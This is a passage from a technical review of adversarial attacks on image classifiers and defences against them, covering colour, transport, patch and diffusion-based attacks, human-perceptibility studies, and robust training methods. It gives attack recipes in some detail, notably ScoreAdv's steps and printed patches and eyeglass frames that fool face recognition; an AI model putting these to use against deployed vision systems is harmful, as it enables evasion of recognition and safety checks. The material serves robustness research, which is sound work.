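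Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, propose one. They study all the inputs that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence, and estimate how many dimensions this region has. To sample it, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the network is confident. They then measure how widely the samples vary with the participation ratio,

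(Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²

where each λⱼ is the variance along one direction. The section on L1 used the same formula to count changed values, and here it counts directions.

An ordinary network's regions had a ratio of about 3,060 for CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. The regions of an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50 had over 130,000 dimensions out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for real photographs. Results were similar for CLIP, a network that matches pictures to captions. Its region for a caption of random letters had about as many dimensions as its regions for real captions.

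A region that extends in nearly every direction should pass close to any image. In a simplified model, where the region is an ellipsoid with d dimensions in a space of D, the expected squared distance from a random image is about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the ellipsoid's typical radius. For CIFAR-10, this falls from about 500 when d is small to about 50 when d equals D. The model gives the right direction but not the right size, since a squared distance of 50 means an L2 distance of about 7, many times larger than a typical L2 budget of 0.5.

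Salvatore and colleagues also compared 18 networks and found that those with lower-dimensional regions had higher robust accuracy. Even in the most robust network, the regions had far more dimensions than real photographs do. If the regions for wrong labels are nearby in almost every direction, L1 changes, warps and fog should all reach them, and shrinking the regions should help against every attack, which would explain the correlation. But Salvatore and colleagues measured robustness only against L∞ attacks at 8/255, so extending their result to other attacks is an inference.

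The comparison with photographs may also overstate the gap between networks and people. The network's samples start as random noise and keep most of that noise's variation when a short climb is enough to reach the region. People would also recognise a cat in a photograph with faint noise added in any direction, but the set of real photographs doesn't include such images. The theory also doesn't explain why training on snow produces a network that resists only snow.

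### Which explanation fits which attack?

The evidence is best for L1 and weakest for fog.

| Attack | Best explanation | Evidence | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | The changes fall outside the L∞ set | L1 and L∞ examples don't overlap, and capping individual changes weakens APGD-L1 on L∞-trained networks | The same holds at the much larger budgets of 2019 |
| JPEG | Strong attacks fall outside the L2 set, while weak ones fall mostly inside it | L2-trained networks resist JPEG attacks far better than L∞-trained ones | The overlap with L2 causes this difference |
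| Elastic | Pixel distance is a poor measure of a warp | Tiny shifts exceed pixel limits, and L∞ robustness partly conflicts with resistance to rotation | The conflict extends from rotation to elastic warps |
| Fog | Lp training makes a network ignore faint detail | Only networks trained on fog had a high UAR against it | All of the explanation |

The fog explanation is a guess based on the MNIST results. Lp training rewards a network for ignoring small differences in brightness, since an attacker could have added them. Fog reduces the contrast of the whole photograph, so real details of the object may become as faint as the changes the network has learned to ignore. An experiment could test this by lowering the contrast of photographs without adding fog and comparing how much accuracy ordinary and Lp-trained networks lose.

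## What other attacks are not limited by an Lp norm?

Besides warping a photograph or drawing fog on it, an attacker can change its colours, move brightness between pixels, cover part of it with a patch, or generate a new picture from scratch. Some of these attacks have their own budgets. Others are *unrestricted*, meaning the image may change in any way as long as people still see the original class.

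### Changing the colours

Hosseini and Poovendran introduced a simple colour attack in 2018. It describes each pixel by its hue (the position on the colour wheel), its saturation (how strong the colour is) and its value (the largest of the red, green and blue numbers). The attack shifts the hue of every pixel by one amount and the saturation by another, and leaves the value unchanged. For example, a hue shift of 120° turns a red pixel of (200, 50, 50) into a green one of (50, 200, 50). Two of the three numbers change by 150, far beyond any usual L∞ budget, but a red car turned green still looks like a car. The attack needs no gradient. It tries random shifts, typically up to 1,000 per image, until one fools the classifier.

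ReColorAdv, which Laidlaw and Feizi published in 2019, applies one function to every colour in the image. The latent variables set where each point on a coarse grid of colours moves, and the attack interpolates for the colours in between. The budget limits how far any colour may move. Pixels of the same colour always change to the same new colour, so the attack can't add noise to a sky of uniform colour. In the tests by Dai and colleagues described earlier, L∞ training protected against this attack better than L2 training did.

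Later colour attacks treat different parts of a picture differently. cAdv alters the colour hints given to a neural network that colours in pictures. Natural Color Fool (NCF) divides the picture into segments, such as wall and floor, and picks colours for each from a library of realistic ones.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested these attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50 in *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment*. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) tested them on a network trained against L∞ changes of 4/255. The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

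| Attack | Ordinary ResNet-50 | L∞-trained ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Hue and saturation | 88.0% | 14.2% |
| cAdv | 97.2% | 30.8% |
| NCF | 91.4% | 92.2% |

L∞ training seems to help a lot against the first two attacks but not at all against NCF. Part of the drop may come from the choice of photographs, because Fazlija and colleagues used the ones their network classified most confidently. This choice also makes NCF's 92.2% more striking.

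### Moving brightness between pixels

The *Wasserstein distance* measures a change to an image by multiplying the amount of brightness moved by how far it moves. Moving 10 units of brightness to the next pixel gives a distance of 10, and moving them five pixels away gives 50. Either change has an L1 norm of 20, because one pixel loses 10 and another gains 10.

In 2019, Wong, Schmidt and Kolter built an attack limited by this distance. It is a form of PGD with an approximate projection, because finding the exact nearest image within the budget would mean solving a transport problem at every step. On CIFAR-10, with a budget just large enough to move 10% of an image's brightness by one pixel, the attack reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 3%. Adversarial training against the attack raised that accuracy to 76%.

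Like the elastic attack, this attack can shift a sharp edge using little of its allowed distortion. It can also split a pixel's brightness and move the parts in different directions, which a warp can't do. But total brightness has to stay the same, so the attack can't lighten or darken the whole photograph.

### Patches and eyeglass frames

A patch attack leaves most of the image alone and does whatever it likes in one region:

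x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · p

Here m is 1 inside the region and 0 elsewhere, and p is the pattern on the patch. A patch covering 5% of a 224 × 224 photograph can change the image by up to about 1.9 million in L1 norm, roughly three times the largest L1 budget from 2019.

The attacker optimises a patch's average effect over many photographs, positions, sizes and angles so that it works when printed. In 2017, researchers at Google made a sticker this way and put it on a table next to a banana. VGG16, a standard classifier, returned "toaster" with 99% confidence. The banana was still in plain view, so there was little doubt about the true label.

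The region can also be an object that someone wears. In 2016, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues printed patterned eyeglass frames to fool face recognition. The system identified one man wearing a pair as the actress Milla Jovovich in about 88% of photographs.

### Generating a new picture

In 2018, Song and colleagues introduced an attack that doesn't need an original image. It uses a generator, a network that turns random numbers into a picture of a requested class. The attacker searches for numbers that produce a picture the target classifier gets wrong but a second classifier still assigns to the requested class. The attack fooled two certified MNIST defences more than 80% of the time. The certificates were still correct, but they covered only small changes to existing digits, and the attack generated new ones.

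The generator was a *generative adversarial network*, a type that is hard to train and often produces poor pictures. Most recent attacks use *diffusion models* instead. A diffusion model learns to predict the noise added to a photograph. It makes a picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time.

Huang and Tang (2025), in *ScoreAdv*, steer this process with the gradient of the classifier they want to fool. It works like this:

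1. Choose a true label, such as "goldfinch", and a wrong one, such as "toaster". Start with an image of random noise.
2. Ask the diffusion model to predict the noise twice, once with the true label and once without. Combine the answers as (1 + s) · (prediction with label) − s · (prediction without), which exaggerates whatever makes the picture look like a goldfinch. Remove a little of the predicted noise.
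3. Push the result x towards the wrong label by adding a · σ² · ∇ₓ log p(wrong label | x). The constant a is 0.3, and σ² is the variance of the fresh noise at that step, so the pushes shrink as the picture becomes clearer.
4. To imitate a particular photograph, add the same level of noise to that photograph and blend it in. A map of the regions that help the classifier recognise the true class sets the weights, so those regions come mostly from the photograph.
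5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no noise is left. The model takes 1,000 denoising steps in all, and the attack pushes only during the last part of them.
6. Add noise to the finished picture, push it towards the wrong label again, and use it as the starting point for another round. Huang and Tang run three rounds and keep the pictures that fool the classifier.

Each denoising step removes part of the previous adversarial change, because the model treats faint grain as noise. The changes that remain are more likely to look like ordinary picture content.

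Huang and Tang made adversarial images against each of four ImageNet classifiers and tested each set on that classifier and nine others. AdvDiff is an earlier diffusion attack.

| Made against | ScoreAdv, same network | ScoreAdv, nine others | AdvDiff, nine others | PGD, nine others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 97.6% | 51.2% | 49.7% | 23.8% |
| VGG19 | 100.0% | 50.9% | 43.7% | 20.8% |
| Inception-v3 | 93.4% | 49.8% | 44.4% | 18.9% |
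| ViT-B | 88.7% | 57.3% | 50.3% | 25.0% |

When the attacker has full access to the network, the diffusion model adds little, since PGD already succeeded 94.4% of the time on the ResNet-50. Its benefit is that the attack transfers better to other networks. ScoreAdv's lead over AdvDiff is less reliable, because much of it comes from two MLP-Mixer networks, which have an unusual design. Without them, the lead for images made against VGG19 falls from 7.2 points to 2.7.

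ScoreAdv also holds up well against purification, a defence that adds noise to an image and uses a diffusion model to remove it. For images made against Inception-v3, purification lowered ScoreAdv's success rate by 18.7 points and PGD's by 51.2. ScoreAdv's drop is probably smaller because its images have already been through a very similar process.

### Other diffusion attacks of 2025 and 2026

APA, an attack by Jiang, Chen and colleagues, starts from a real photograph. It first trains a small set of extra weights so that the diffusion model reproduces it reliably. It then converts the photograph into the noise that would generate it, and optimises that noise to fool a classifier. Images made against an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled it 99.7% of the time and nine other networks 88.0% of the time on average. The average on the other networks was 59.5% for ACA, an earlier diffusion attack, and 41.9%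 for NCF.

APA does worse than ACA against adversarial training. Its images, made against an ordinary vision transformer, fooled an adversarially trained one 42.1% of the time, compared with 51.1% for ACA. APA is also more restricted than its description suggests, because it keeps every noise value within 0.4 of its starting point. Like the fog attack, it limits the Lp norm of changes to its latent variables but not of changes to the pixels.

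These attacks usually make images against a network the attacker has and rely on those images also fooling the target. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) instead queries the target and uses the scores it returns. It also uses extra queries to search for an instruction to the diffusion model that moves the image towards the boundary between two labels.

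In *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) generate adversarial examples from a written description. They also generate three-dimensional objects, optimising each over many camera positions so that it can fool a classifier from different angles.

Researchers now also use the same methods to attack models that combine pictures and text. Jiang, Chen and colleagues extended APA to visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about a picture. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) surveys diffusion attacks on text, vision and vision-language models.

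### Should attacks have a distance limit at all?

The idea of unrestricted attacks comes from an argument about what real attackers do. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) sorted attackers by what they are free to submit and looked for a realistic example of each kind.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| a given image with a change nobody can detect | no compelling example found |
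| a given image with any change that keeps its content | an illegal stream of a boxing match |
| anything that looks genuine | a disguise that gets past face recognition and guards |
| anything with the required content | a spam advert sent as a picture |
| anything at all | a fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

Viewers of an illegal stream don't mind a cropped picture or a strange border, as long as they can follow the fight. The spammer doesn't start from a given image. An undetectable change might help some attackers avoid discovery for longer, but Gilmer and colleagues found no system where an attacker would need one.

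They also examined the examples that papers on defences use to justify distance limits. One common example is a stop sign with subtle changes that fool a self-driving car. An attacker could more easily cover the sign with a bag or knock it over, which works every time and takes no knowledge of machine learning. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the car has to cope with missing ones anyway.

Gilmer and colleagues accepted limits on attacks if they matched a real threat. For example, they accepted an earlier spam study's limit on the number of changed features because the study justified it. They also objected to scoring defences by robust accuracy, because it is an average over randomly chosen test images, and many attackers can choose which image to start from.

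Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, proposed a contest without any distance limit. The rules were:

- A defence looks at a picture and answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". It has to classify at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures correctly, so it can't abstain on everything.
- Attackers get the complete model and may submit any picture.
- Human judges label each submission. If they all agree that it clearly shows a bird and the defence answers "bicycle", or the reverse, the defence is broken.
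- The first defence to survive 90 days wins half of the prize money.

The contest has only two classes, which people rarely confuse, so the judges could settle the true label of almost any picture. Google Research's *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* invited researchers to start with a warm-up against three fixed attacks, two that change pixels and one that rotates and shifts the image. The project's page, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, lists a baseline network that scored 98.8% in its best test and 2.5% in its worst. According to the page, the contest will begin once someone has conclusively solved the warm-up, which is still listed as under way, so the contest seems never to have started.

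The main argument for keeping a distance limit is that it makes robustness measurable. Under the contest's rules, a classifier that fails on one picture in a million gets the same result as one that fails on half. A fixed perturbation set gives each classifier a robust accuracy, so researchers can compare defences and notice small improvements. It also makes certificates possible. Nobody can prove that a classifier correctly handles every picture people would call a bird, because nobody can write down the set of all such pictures.

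Gilmer and colleagues partly answered this by pointing out that later work had shown 18 published defences to be weaker than reported, so the measurements were less dependable than they looked. AutoAttack has since made Lp measurements much more reliable, but it doesn't make them more relevant to attackers such as spammers. The warm-up suggests that Brown and colleagues also saw a use for limited attacks, at least as a first test. Kaufmann and colleagues tested on many different attacks, each with its own budget, which still allows robustness to be measured and covers more of what attackers might do.

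### Does the true label survive?

An unrestricted attack can produce a false success by changing what the picture shows. If the target label is "toaster", the attack can draw something that looks like a toaster, but the classifier is then right, or at least not clearly wrong, to give that label. Attacks that push a picture towards a chosen label steer the diffusion model towards such changes.

An attack can take a shortcut to fooling the classifier by letting the picture drift away from the original, which Jiang, Chen and colleagues call *reward hacking*. When they optimised for similarity and for fooling the classifier at the same time, giving more weight to similarity made the attack less successful. APA therefore handles the two goals in separate stages.

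Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues (2026) found in *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* that strong attacks can visibly distort a picture's main subject. They measured the distortion with automatic tools that compare the subject's appearance and position before and after the attack.

Their remedy is a *carrier*, a second object in the background that takes up part of the change. It works because the attack scales its gradient to a fixed overall size at each step. The subject's share of the change is

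‖g_S‖ / √(‖g_S‖² + ‖g_C‖² + ‖g_R‖²)

where g_S, g_C and g_R are the parts of the gradient on the subject, the carrier and the rest of the picture. If the subject's part has length 3 and the rest has length 4, the subject's share is 3/5, or 60%. Adding a carrier with a gradient of length 12 reduces it to 3/13, or 23%.

But the carrier can be an object from the attacker's target class, and Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues found that attacks transferred better to other networks when the carrier was more like that class. A photograph of a dog with a toaster behind it has two reasonable labels, so "toaster" is hardly a mistake. Fazlija and colleagues excluded photographs containing two ImageNet objects from their tests for this reason. Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues judge success partly by whether people still see the dog as the main subject, which is a weaker requirement than the classifier being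 wrong. Their carriers from classes other than the target avoid most of this problem.

Unclear boundaries between classes cause a similar problem for attacks that start from a written description. A classifier may give a more general or more specific name for the right object, and counting that as an error would exaggerate the attack's success. Hu and colleagues therefore use a hierarchy of labels to decide which answers are wrong.

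The success rates for ScoreAdv and APA are based only on the classifier's answers, so they are upper limits on how often the attacks produce true adversarial examples. Finding the real rates would require a labelling study like the one for the 2023 ImageNet-UA benchmark.

### Do the images look natural?

Many papers on unrestricted attacks say that people won't notice the changes. Fazlija and colleagues found that most either didn't test this or relied on automatic measures, and that the existing human studies were too weak to settle it. SCOOTER is their standard procedure for testing it properly:

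1. Recruit people online who say they are fluent in English and not colour-blind. Show them five colour-vision images, and exclude anyone who gets one wrong.
2. Explain common kinds of editing, then show six pairs of photographs, each with one edited and one unedited picture. Exclude anyone who can't spot the edited one in at least five pairs.
3. Show each person 106 images one at a time: 50 real photographs, 50 successful attacks and 6 attention checks. Ask them to rate each from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Exclude anyone who fails two or more attention checks.
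4. Compare the average ratings of real and attacked images with an *equivalence test*. An attack passes only if the data show that the two averages differ by less than 0.2.

The last step matters because an ordinary statistical test checks for a difference, and a small study can easily miss one that exists. With an equivalence test, an attack passes only if there is evidence that any difference is small. Fazlija and colleagues chose 0.2 because, when they simulated millions of groups of 50 raters, the groups' average ratings of the real photographs varied by up to about that much.

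In tests of six attacks, 346 raters gave 17,300 ratings to real photographs and another 17,300 to attacked ones. None of the six attacks passed. A seventh attack, GA-DMI-FSA, also failed in a later test with 50 raters. It comes from the method that won a 2021 competition for unrestricted attacks.

| Attack | Type | Fooled the network | Rating, attacked | Rating, real | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
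| Hue and saturation | colour | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | colour | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | colour | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | diffusion | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | diffusion | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | diffusion | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| GA-DMI-FSA | transfer | 3.6% | −0.52 | 0.49 | 1.01 |

There is little doubt that people can tell the images apart, because even the smallest gap is five times the permitted 0.2. Failing an equivalence test would not prove this on its own.

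Fazlija and colleagues' figures suggest a strong trade-off between an attack's success rate and how well it escapes notice, although the paper concludes that the two don't correlate. The two attacks with the highest ratings fooled the network least often, and NCF, with the lowest rating, fooled it most often. The rank correlation between success and noticeability is about 0.9, though seven attacks are too few to be sure of its size.

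The study's conditions also made the attacks easier to notice. The raters had just practised spotting edits, and half of the photographs they rated were attacked, so they were probably far more suspicious than someone scrolling past a picture. The network had L∞ training, so fooling it may have required larger changes. Fazlija and colleagues also tested the finished images on four ordinary networks, but they didn't have people rate images made specifically to fool an ordinary network. Such images might be harder to spot.

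SCOOTER measures whether an image looks edited, not whether it keeps its true label. NCF's strange colours make its edits obvious, but the object often remains easy to recognise. ACA's images got better ratings, but Fazlija and colleagues describe them as entirely new pictures that only vaguely resemble the originals, often with an abstract version of the main object, so some may have lost their true label. Visible edits could ruin a disguise, but they wouldn't stop someone from illegally streaming a boxing match, because the audience wouldn't mind them.

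Automatic measures were a poor substitute for the raters. A combined ranking from eight such measures put NCF first, although people found it the easiest to spot. This weakens the evidence that ScoreAdv's pictures look natural, since Huang and Tang based that claim mainly on automatic measures.

Fazlija and colleagues also had GPT-4o, a vision-language model that OpenAI released in 2024, rate the images. It rated 95.8% of the real photographs as real and 94.7% of NCF's images as modified, but it rated only 61.4% of ACA's images and 29.5% of AdvPP's as modified. A full set of ratings from the model would cost about $5, compared with about £215 for a human study. The model is therefore a cheap way to reject obvious failures, but an attack whose images it rates as real still needs testing on people.

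## Which defences work against attacks they were not trained on?

Several defences do better than plain L∞ or L2 training against unforeseen attacks, but most gains are modest, and many of the defences lower accuracy on unaltered images. Purification cleans an image before classification. Its robust accuracy fell sharply once researchers attacked it properly, although it had at first looked like an exception.

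### Training against a perceptual distance

Since pixel distance is a poor measure of what people see, one remedy is to keep adversarial training and replace the norm. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi did this in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, using a distance called LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity). It measures how differently a neural network reacts to two images:

1. Run both images through a network such as AlexNet, an early image classifier. Record the outputs of each layer, which form a grid with a list of numbers at each position.
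2. Scale the list at each position to length 1, so (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8).
3. Divide each layer's numbers by the square root of its number of positions, so that large layers don't count for more.
4. Join the results into one long list, φ(x), and compute d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂.

If the outputs at a position change from (3, 4) to (6, 8), the scaled list stays the same and that position adds nothing to the distance. If they change from (3, 4) to (4, 3) instead, the position contributes a squared difference of 0.08. With AlexNet's five layers, the distance can't exceed about 3.2, and a typical attack budget is 0.5.

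Laidlaw and colleagues checked LPIPS distance against human vision by showing people an original and an attacked image for one second each, a quarter-second apart, and asking whether they were the same. This study produced the 0.94 correlation mentioned earlier. Attacks that people noticed about equally often had similar LPIPS distances but very different Lp distances. An L2 or L∞ budget would have to allow a huge set of perturbations to cover all these attacks, whereas a moderate LPIPS budget covers most of them.

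PGD is difficult to run under an LPIPS budget because the best step and the projection no longer have simple formulas. Laidlaw and colleagues built two attacks that handle this problem differently.

*Perceptual PGD* (PPGD) treats φ as linear near the current image. If J is the Jacobian of φ at that image and g is the gradient of the attacker's loss, the best small step points along (JᵀJ)⁻¹g. PPGD approximates both this step and the projection that follows.

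The *Lagrangian Perceptual Attack* (LPA) replaces the hard limit with a penalty and maximises

L(x′) − λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε)

The penalty is zero within the budget and grows steadily outside it. LPA tries different values of λ and projects the final image back within the budget.

*Perceptual adversarial training* (PAT) trains a classifier against a faster version of LPA that skips the search for λ and the final projection. The perceptual distance can be computed with a separate AlexNet or with the network being trained. The table gives accuracy in per cent for ResNet-50s on ImageNet-100. "All five" is the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every attack from L∞ to ReColorAdv.

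| Training | Unaltered | L∞ | L2 | JPEG | stAdv | ReColorAdv | All five | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 81.7 | 55.7 | 3.7 | 10.8 | 4.6 | 37.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| L2 | 75.3 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 56.6 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 12.3 | 0.5 |
| PAT, AlexNet distance | 75.7 | 46.8 | 41.0 | 55.9 | 39.0 | 40.8 | 25.5 | 1.6 |
| PAT, own distance | 72.6 | 45.0 | 37.7 | 53.0 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 32.5 | 2.4 |

PAT does about as well as L2 training against L∞, L2 and JPEG attacks. It does better against the warping and colour attacks, which L2 training handles poorly.

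On CIFAR-10, PAT with the AlexNet distance classified 27.8% of images correctly under all four attacks tested. Training directly on those attacks with the highest-loss rule gave 21.4% and took four times as long, but it classified 84.0% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 71.6% for PAT. When PAT measured distance with the classifier being trained instead of AlexNet, its accuracy was 82.4% on unaltered images and 21.9% under the four attacks, barely better than direct training.

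PAT's weak point is LPA, the attack it was designed to resist. The CIFAR-10 network was trained using the AlexNet distance and a budget of 1, yet LPA reduced its accuracy to 9.8% with a budget of 0.5. Many of the images that fool the network are therefore well inside the perturbation set used in training. The fast version of LPA used during training probably failed to find them, so the network never learned to resist them.

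### Penalising changes in the output

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, added a penalty for how far an attack can move a network's output. Let h be a feature extractor, the part of a network that turns an image into a list of numbers. Its *variation* over a perturbation set N is

V(h, N) = average over images x of [ max over x₁, x₂ in N(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ ]

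Suppose the defender trains on a set S and the attacker uses a larger set T that contains it. Then

loss under T − loss under S ≤ ρ · σ · V(h, T)

where σ limits how fast the network's scores can change with the features, and ρ limits how fast the loss can change with the scores. The worst image in S is also in T, so the features of the two worst images can't differ by more than the variation over T.

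The defender doesn't know T, so this bound is of no use in training by itself. The paper therefore introduces an *expansion function* s, which converts variation over S into a limit on variation over T:

V(h, T) ≤ s( V(h, S) )

This bound must hold for every feature extractor the training could produce. The function must also increase with its input, be at least as large as its input, and shrink to zero as its input does. If such a function exists, the defender can reduce the bound for T by reducing the variation over S, without seeing T.

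For a linear feature extractor, it is easy to bound how much the features vary under the test attacks, T, using how much they vary under the training attacks, S. Suppose S contains L2 changes of up to 0.5 to CIFAR-10 images, and T also includes L∞ changes of up to 8/255. Those L∞ changes have an L2 length of at most 1.74, so the variation over T is at most 3.5 times the variation over S.

If S contains only the original image, the variation over S is always zero, however large the variation over T is, so no expansion function exists. A sufficiently flexible neural network could cause the same problem if its output were constant throughout S but changed abruptly just outside it.

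The bound is therefore informative only if real networks don't behave like this, and if s grows slowly enough to keep the bound below the largest possible loss. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal measured variation in hundreds of saved versions of ResNet-18 networks and found that a straight line with a fairly small slope worked as an expansion function. But they measured only L2 and L∞ attacks, so their results don't show whether the same holds for warps or fog. They also acknowledge that the bound can be loose and may predict the loss poorly.

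*Variation regularisation* (VR) adds λ times the variation over S to the usual adversarial training loss. PGD estimates the variation by perturbing two copies of each image so that the network's outputs for them are as far apart as possible. The table gives results in per cent for ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10. The last two columns count an image only if the network also classifies it correctly under the training attack, and "all attacks" adds stronger L∞ and L2 attacks, stAdv and ReColorAdv.

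| Training | Unaltered | Training attack | stAdv | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 88.5 | 66.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| L2 with VR | 85.2 | 67.4 | 34.4 | 11.8 |
| L∞ | 82.8 | 47.5 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| L∞ with VR | 72.9 | 48.8 | 18.6 | 12.6 |

VR does not lower accuracy against the training attack, but it lowers accuracy on unaltered images, by ten points for L∞-trained networks. With VR, the loss of these networks also rose less under L1 attacks. Part of this effect may occur only because the VR penalty shrinks the network's scores, which makes the loss change less whether or not the network classifies more images correctly.

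VR also works with PAT. On CIFAR-10, with a training budget of 0.5, adding VR raised accuracy under all four attacks from 2.1% to 24.9% and lowered accuracy on unaltered images only from 86.6% to 85.1%. The resulting model is nearly as robust as one trained using PAT with a budget of 1, and far more accurate on unaltered images.

With a budget of 1, VR raised accuracy under LPA from 9.8% to 30.8%, but accuracy under the other four attacks together rose only from 27.8% to 28.8%. The LPA figure may be too high. PPGD, which has the same budget, left accuracy at 56.9%, so it failed on many images where LPA succeeded, and a better search might succeed on more.

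Kaufmann and colleagues compared these methods on ImageNet-100 using the eight core attacks of their 2023 benchmark, none of which the methods had used in training.

| Training | Unaltered images | UA2 |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 88.7% | 3.2% |
| L∞ | 79.7% | 17.5% |
| L2 | 71.6% | 25.0% |
| PAT | 75.0% | 26.2% |
| PAT with VR | 69.4% | 29.5% |

PAT's lead over L2 training is only 1.2 points here, compared with 20 points in its own paper's test. UA2 is an average over attacks, so resisting all of them earns no extra credit. The eight attacks also include JPEG, against which L2 training is strong, but no colour attack. The L2-trained network's large budget may also explain why PAT was more accurate on unaltered images. Adding VR gave a larger gain but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 5.6 points, a drop that hardly appeared on CIFAR-10.

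### Training on more varied images

Some methods vary the training images more without training on attacks outside the Lp norms. *Meta Noise Generation* (MNG), which Madaan, Shin and Hwang published in 2021, trains a second network to produce noise that helps the classifier resist several Lp attacks at once. *PixMix* mixes training photographs with complicated pictures such as fractals. It uses no attacks, but developers can combine it with adversarial training.

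Kaufmann and colleagues tested both on CIFAR-10. For comparison, the last two rows repeat the earlier results for training on a much larger set of generated images.

| Training | Unaltered images | UA2 |
|---|---|---|
| L∞, baseline for MNG | 86.5% | 39.8% |
| MNG | 88.9% | 51.1% |
| PixMix alone | 95.1% | 15.0% |
| L∞ at 8/255, baseline for PixMix | 84.3% | 41.4% |
| L∞ at 8/255 with PixMix | 87.1% | 47.4% |
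| L∞ at 4/255, generated images | 92.4% | 51.5% |
| L2 at 0.5, generated images | 95.2% | 51.2% |

MNG and PixMix also improved accuracy on unaltered images, unlike PAT and VR. PixMix does little unless it is combined with attacks. Plain Lp training on generated images matched MNG's UA2 and kept more accuracy on unaltered images. It needs no new training method, but it needs a good image generator and much more computation.

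The paper's text compares MNG with an L2-trained network that scored 21.4%, about thirty points below MNG. That network was supposedly trained with an L2 budget of 2. This is hard to believe, because it had 95.5% accuracy on unaltered images, while another network in the same paper had only 82.3% after training with a budget of 1. The true budget was probably much smaller. The network trained with a budget of 1 scored 45.8%, so MNG's lead over L2 training is probably closer to five points than thirty.

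Without adversarial training, training on varied images helped much less on full ImageNet. CutMix, which pastes a piece of one photograph into another, raised a ResNet-50's UA2 from 1.6% to 6.1%. AugMix combined with DeepAugment reached only 1.8%.

### Larger networks and pretraining

Networks have also become somewhat more robust to unforeseen attacks without being trained for it. ConvNeXt-V2 improves on ConvNeXt-V1 by first learning to fill in hidden parts of images, which needs no labels, and by adding a layer that rescales the network's internal values. Kaufmann and colleagues compared similarly sized versions of the two networks on ImageNet.

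| Parameters | V1, unaltered | V1, UA2 | V2, unaltered | V2, UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 million | 82.1% | 5.1% | 83.0% | 9.8% |
| 89 million | 83.8% | 9.7% | 84.9% | 14.9% |
| 198 million | 84.3% | 10.6% | 85.8% | 19.1% |

V2 gained at least 4.7 points at every size, while accuracy on unaltered images rose by at most 1.5 points. The comparison can't show which of the two changes was responsible. Size also helped up to a point, but the largest V2 network scored 17.7%, less than the version with 198 million parameters.

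These networks still have no accuracy under JPEG or L∞ attacks, so an attacker who can choose the attack would use one of those. Their other scores may also be too high, for the same reason as DINOv2's.

Large networks can be combined with adversarial training, as in the L∞-trained vision transformer from the earlier comparison, which kept 52.6% accuracy under JPEG attacks. The strongest Lp-robust ImageNet classifiers now combine the two. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) uses four high-performing examples, all trained on L∞ attacks with a budget of 4/255, including large ConvNeXt and Swin networks.

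A network trained with one attack budget can overfit to that budget. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (Hou and Liu, 2026) trains one network over a range of budgets and gives it the attack strength as an extra input. An added component, which increases the number of parameters by 4.6%, adjusts the network to that strength. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, this network matched or beat separate networks trained for individual budgets, and it worked at budgets absent from training. The method addresses unforeseen budgets, which is an easier problem than addressing unforeseen kinds of attack.

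### Adapting after a new attack appears

A defender may not need to anticipate every attack if the network can learn to resist new ones quickly. The difficulty is that training on a new attack tends to erase resistance to earlier ones. Dai and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2025 called *regularised continual robust training*. The network first trains on one known attack, then receives a short round of further training whenever a new attack appears. Both stages include a penalty on the largest distance between the network's scores for the original image and for an attacked one:

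max over x′ in C(x) of ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖₂

Here h(x) is the network's list of scores and C(x) is the perturbation set. This quantity is close to the variation penalty, which measures the distance between the scores of two attacked images. For the same perturbation set, the variation is always between one and two times this quantity.

Their bound compares the losses under any two attacks:

loss₁ − loss₂ ≤ M · (average score distance under attack 1 + average score distance under attack 2) + D

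M limits how fast the loss can change with the scores, and D accounts for the error from estimating the averages from a sample. D is about 0.014 at 95% confidence when the loss is between 0 and 1 and the sample has 10,000 images.

The bound needs no expansion function, and it can compare an L∞ attack with a warp because neither perturbation set has to contain the other. But for an unforeseen attack, the defender can't measure or penalise the second distance. The bound also requires a loss that changes gradually and has a maximum. Cross-entropy has no maximum, and counting errors gives a loss that jumps from 0 to 1, so strictly the bound applies to a loss such as capped cross-entropy.

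The main test applied L2, stAdv, L∞ and ReColorAdv attacks, in that order, to a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. The table shows the final accuracy and training time for several ways of updating the network.

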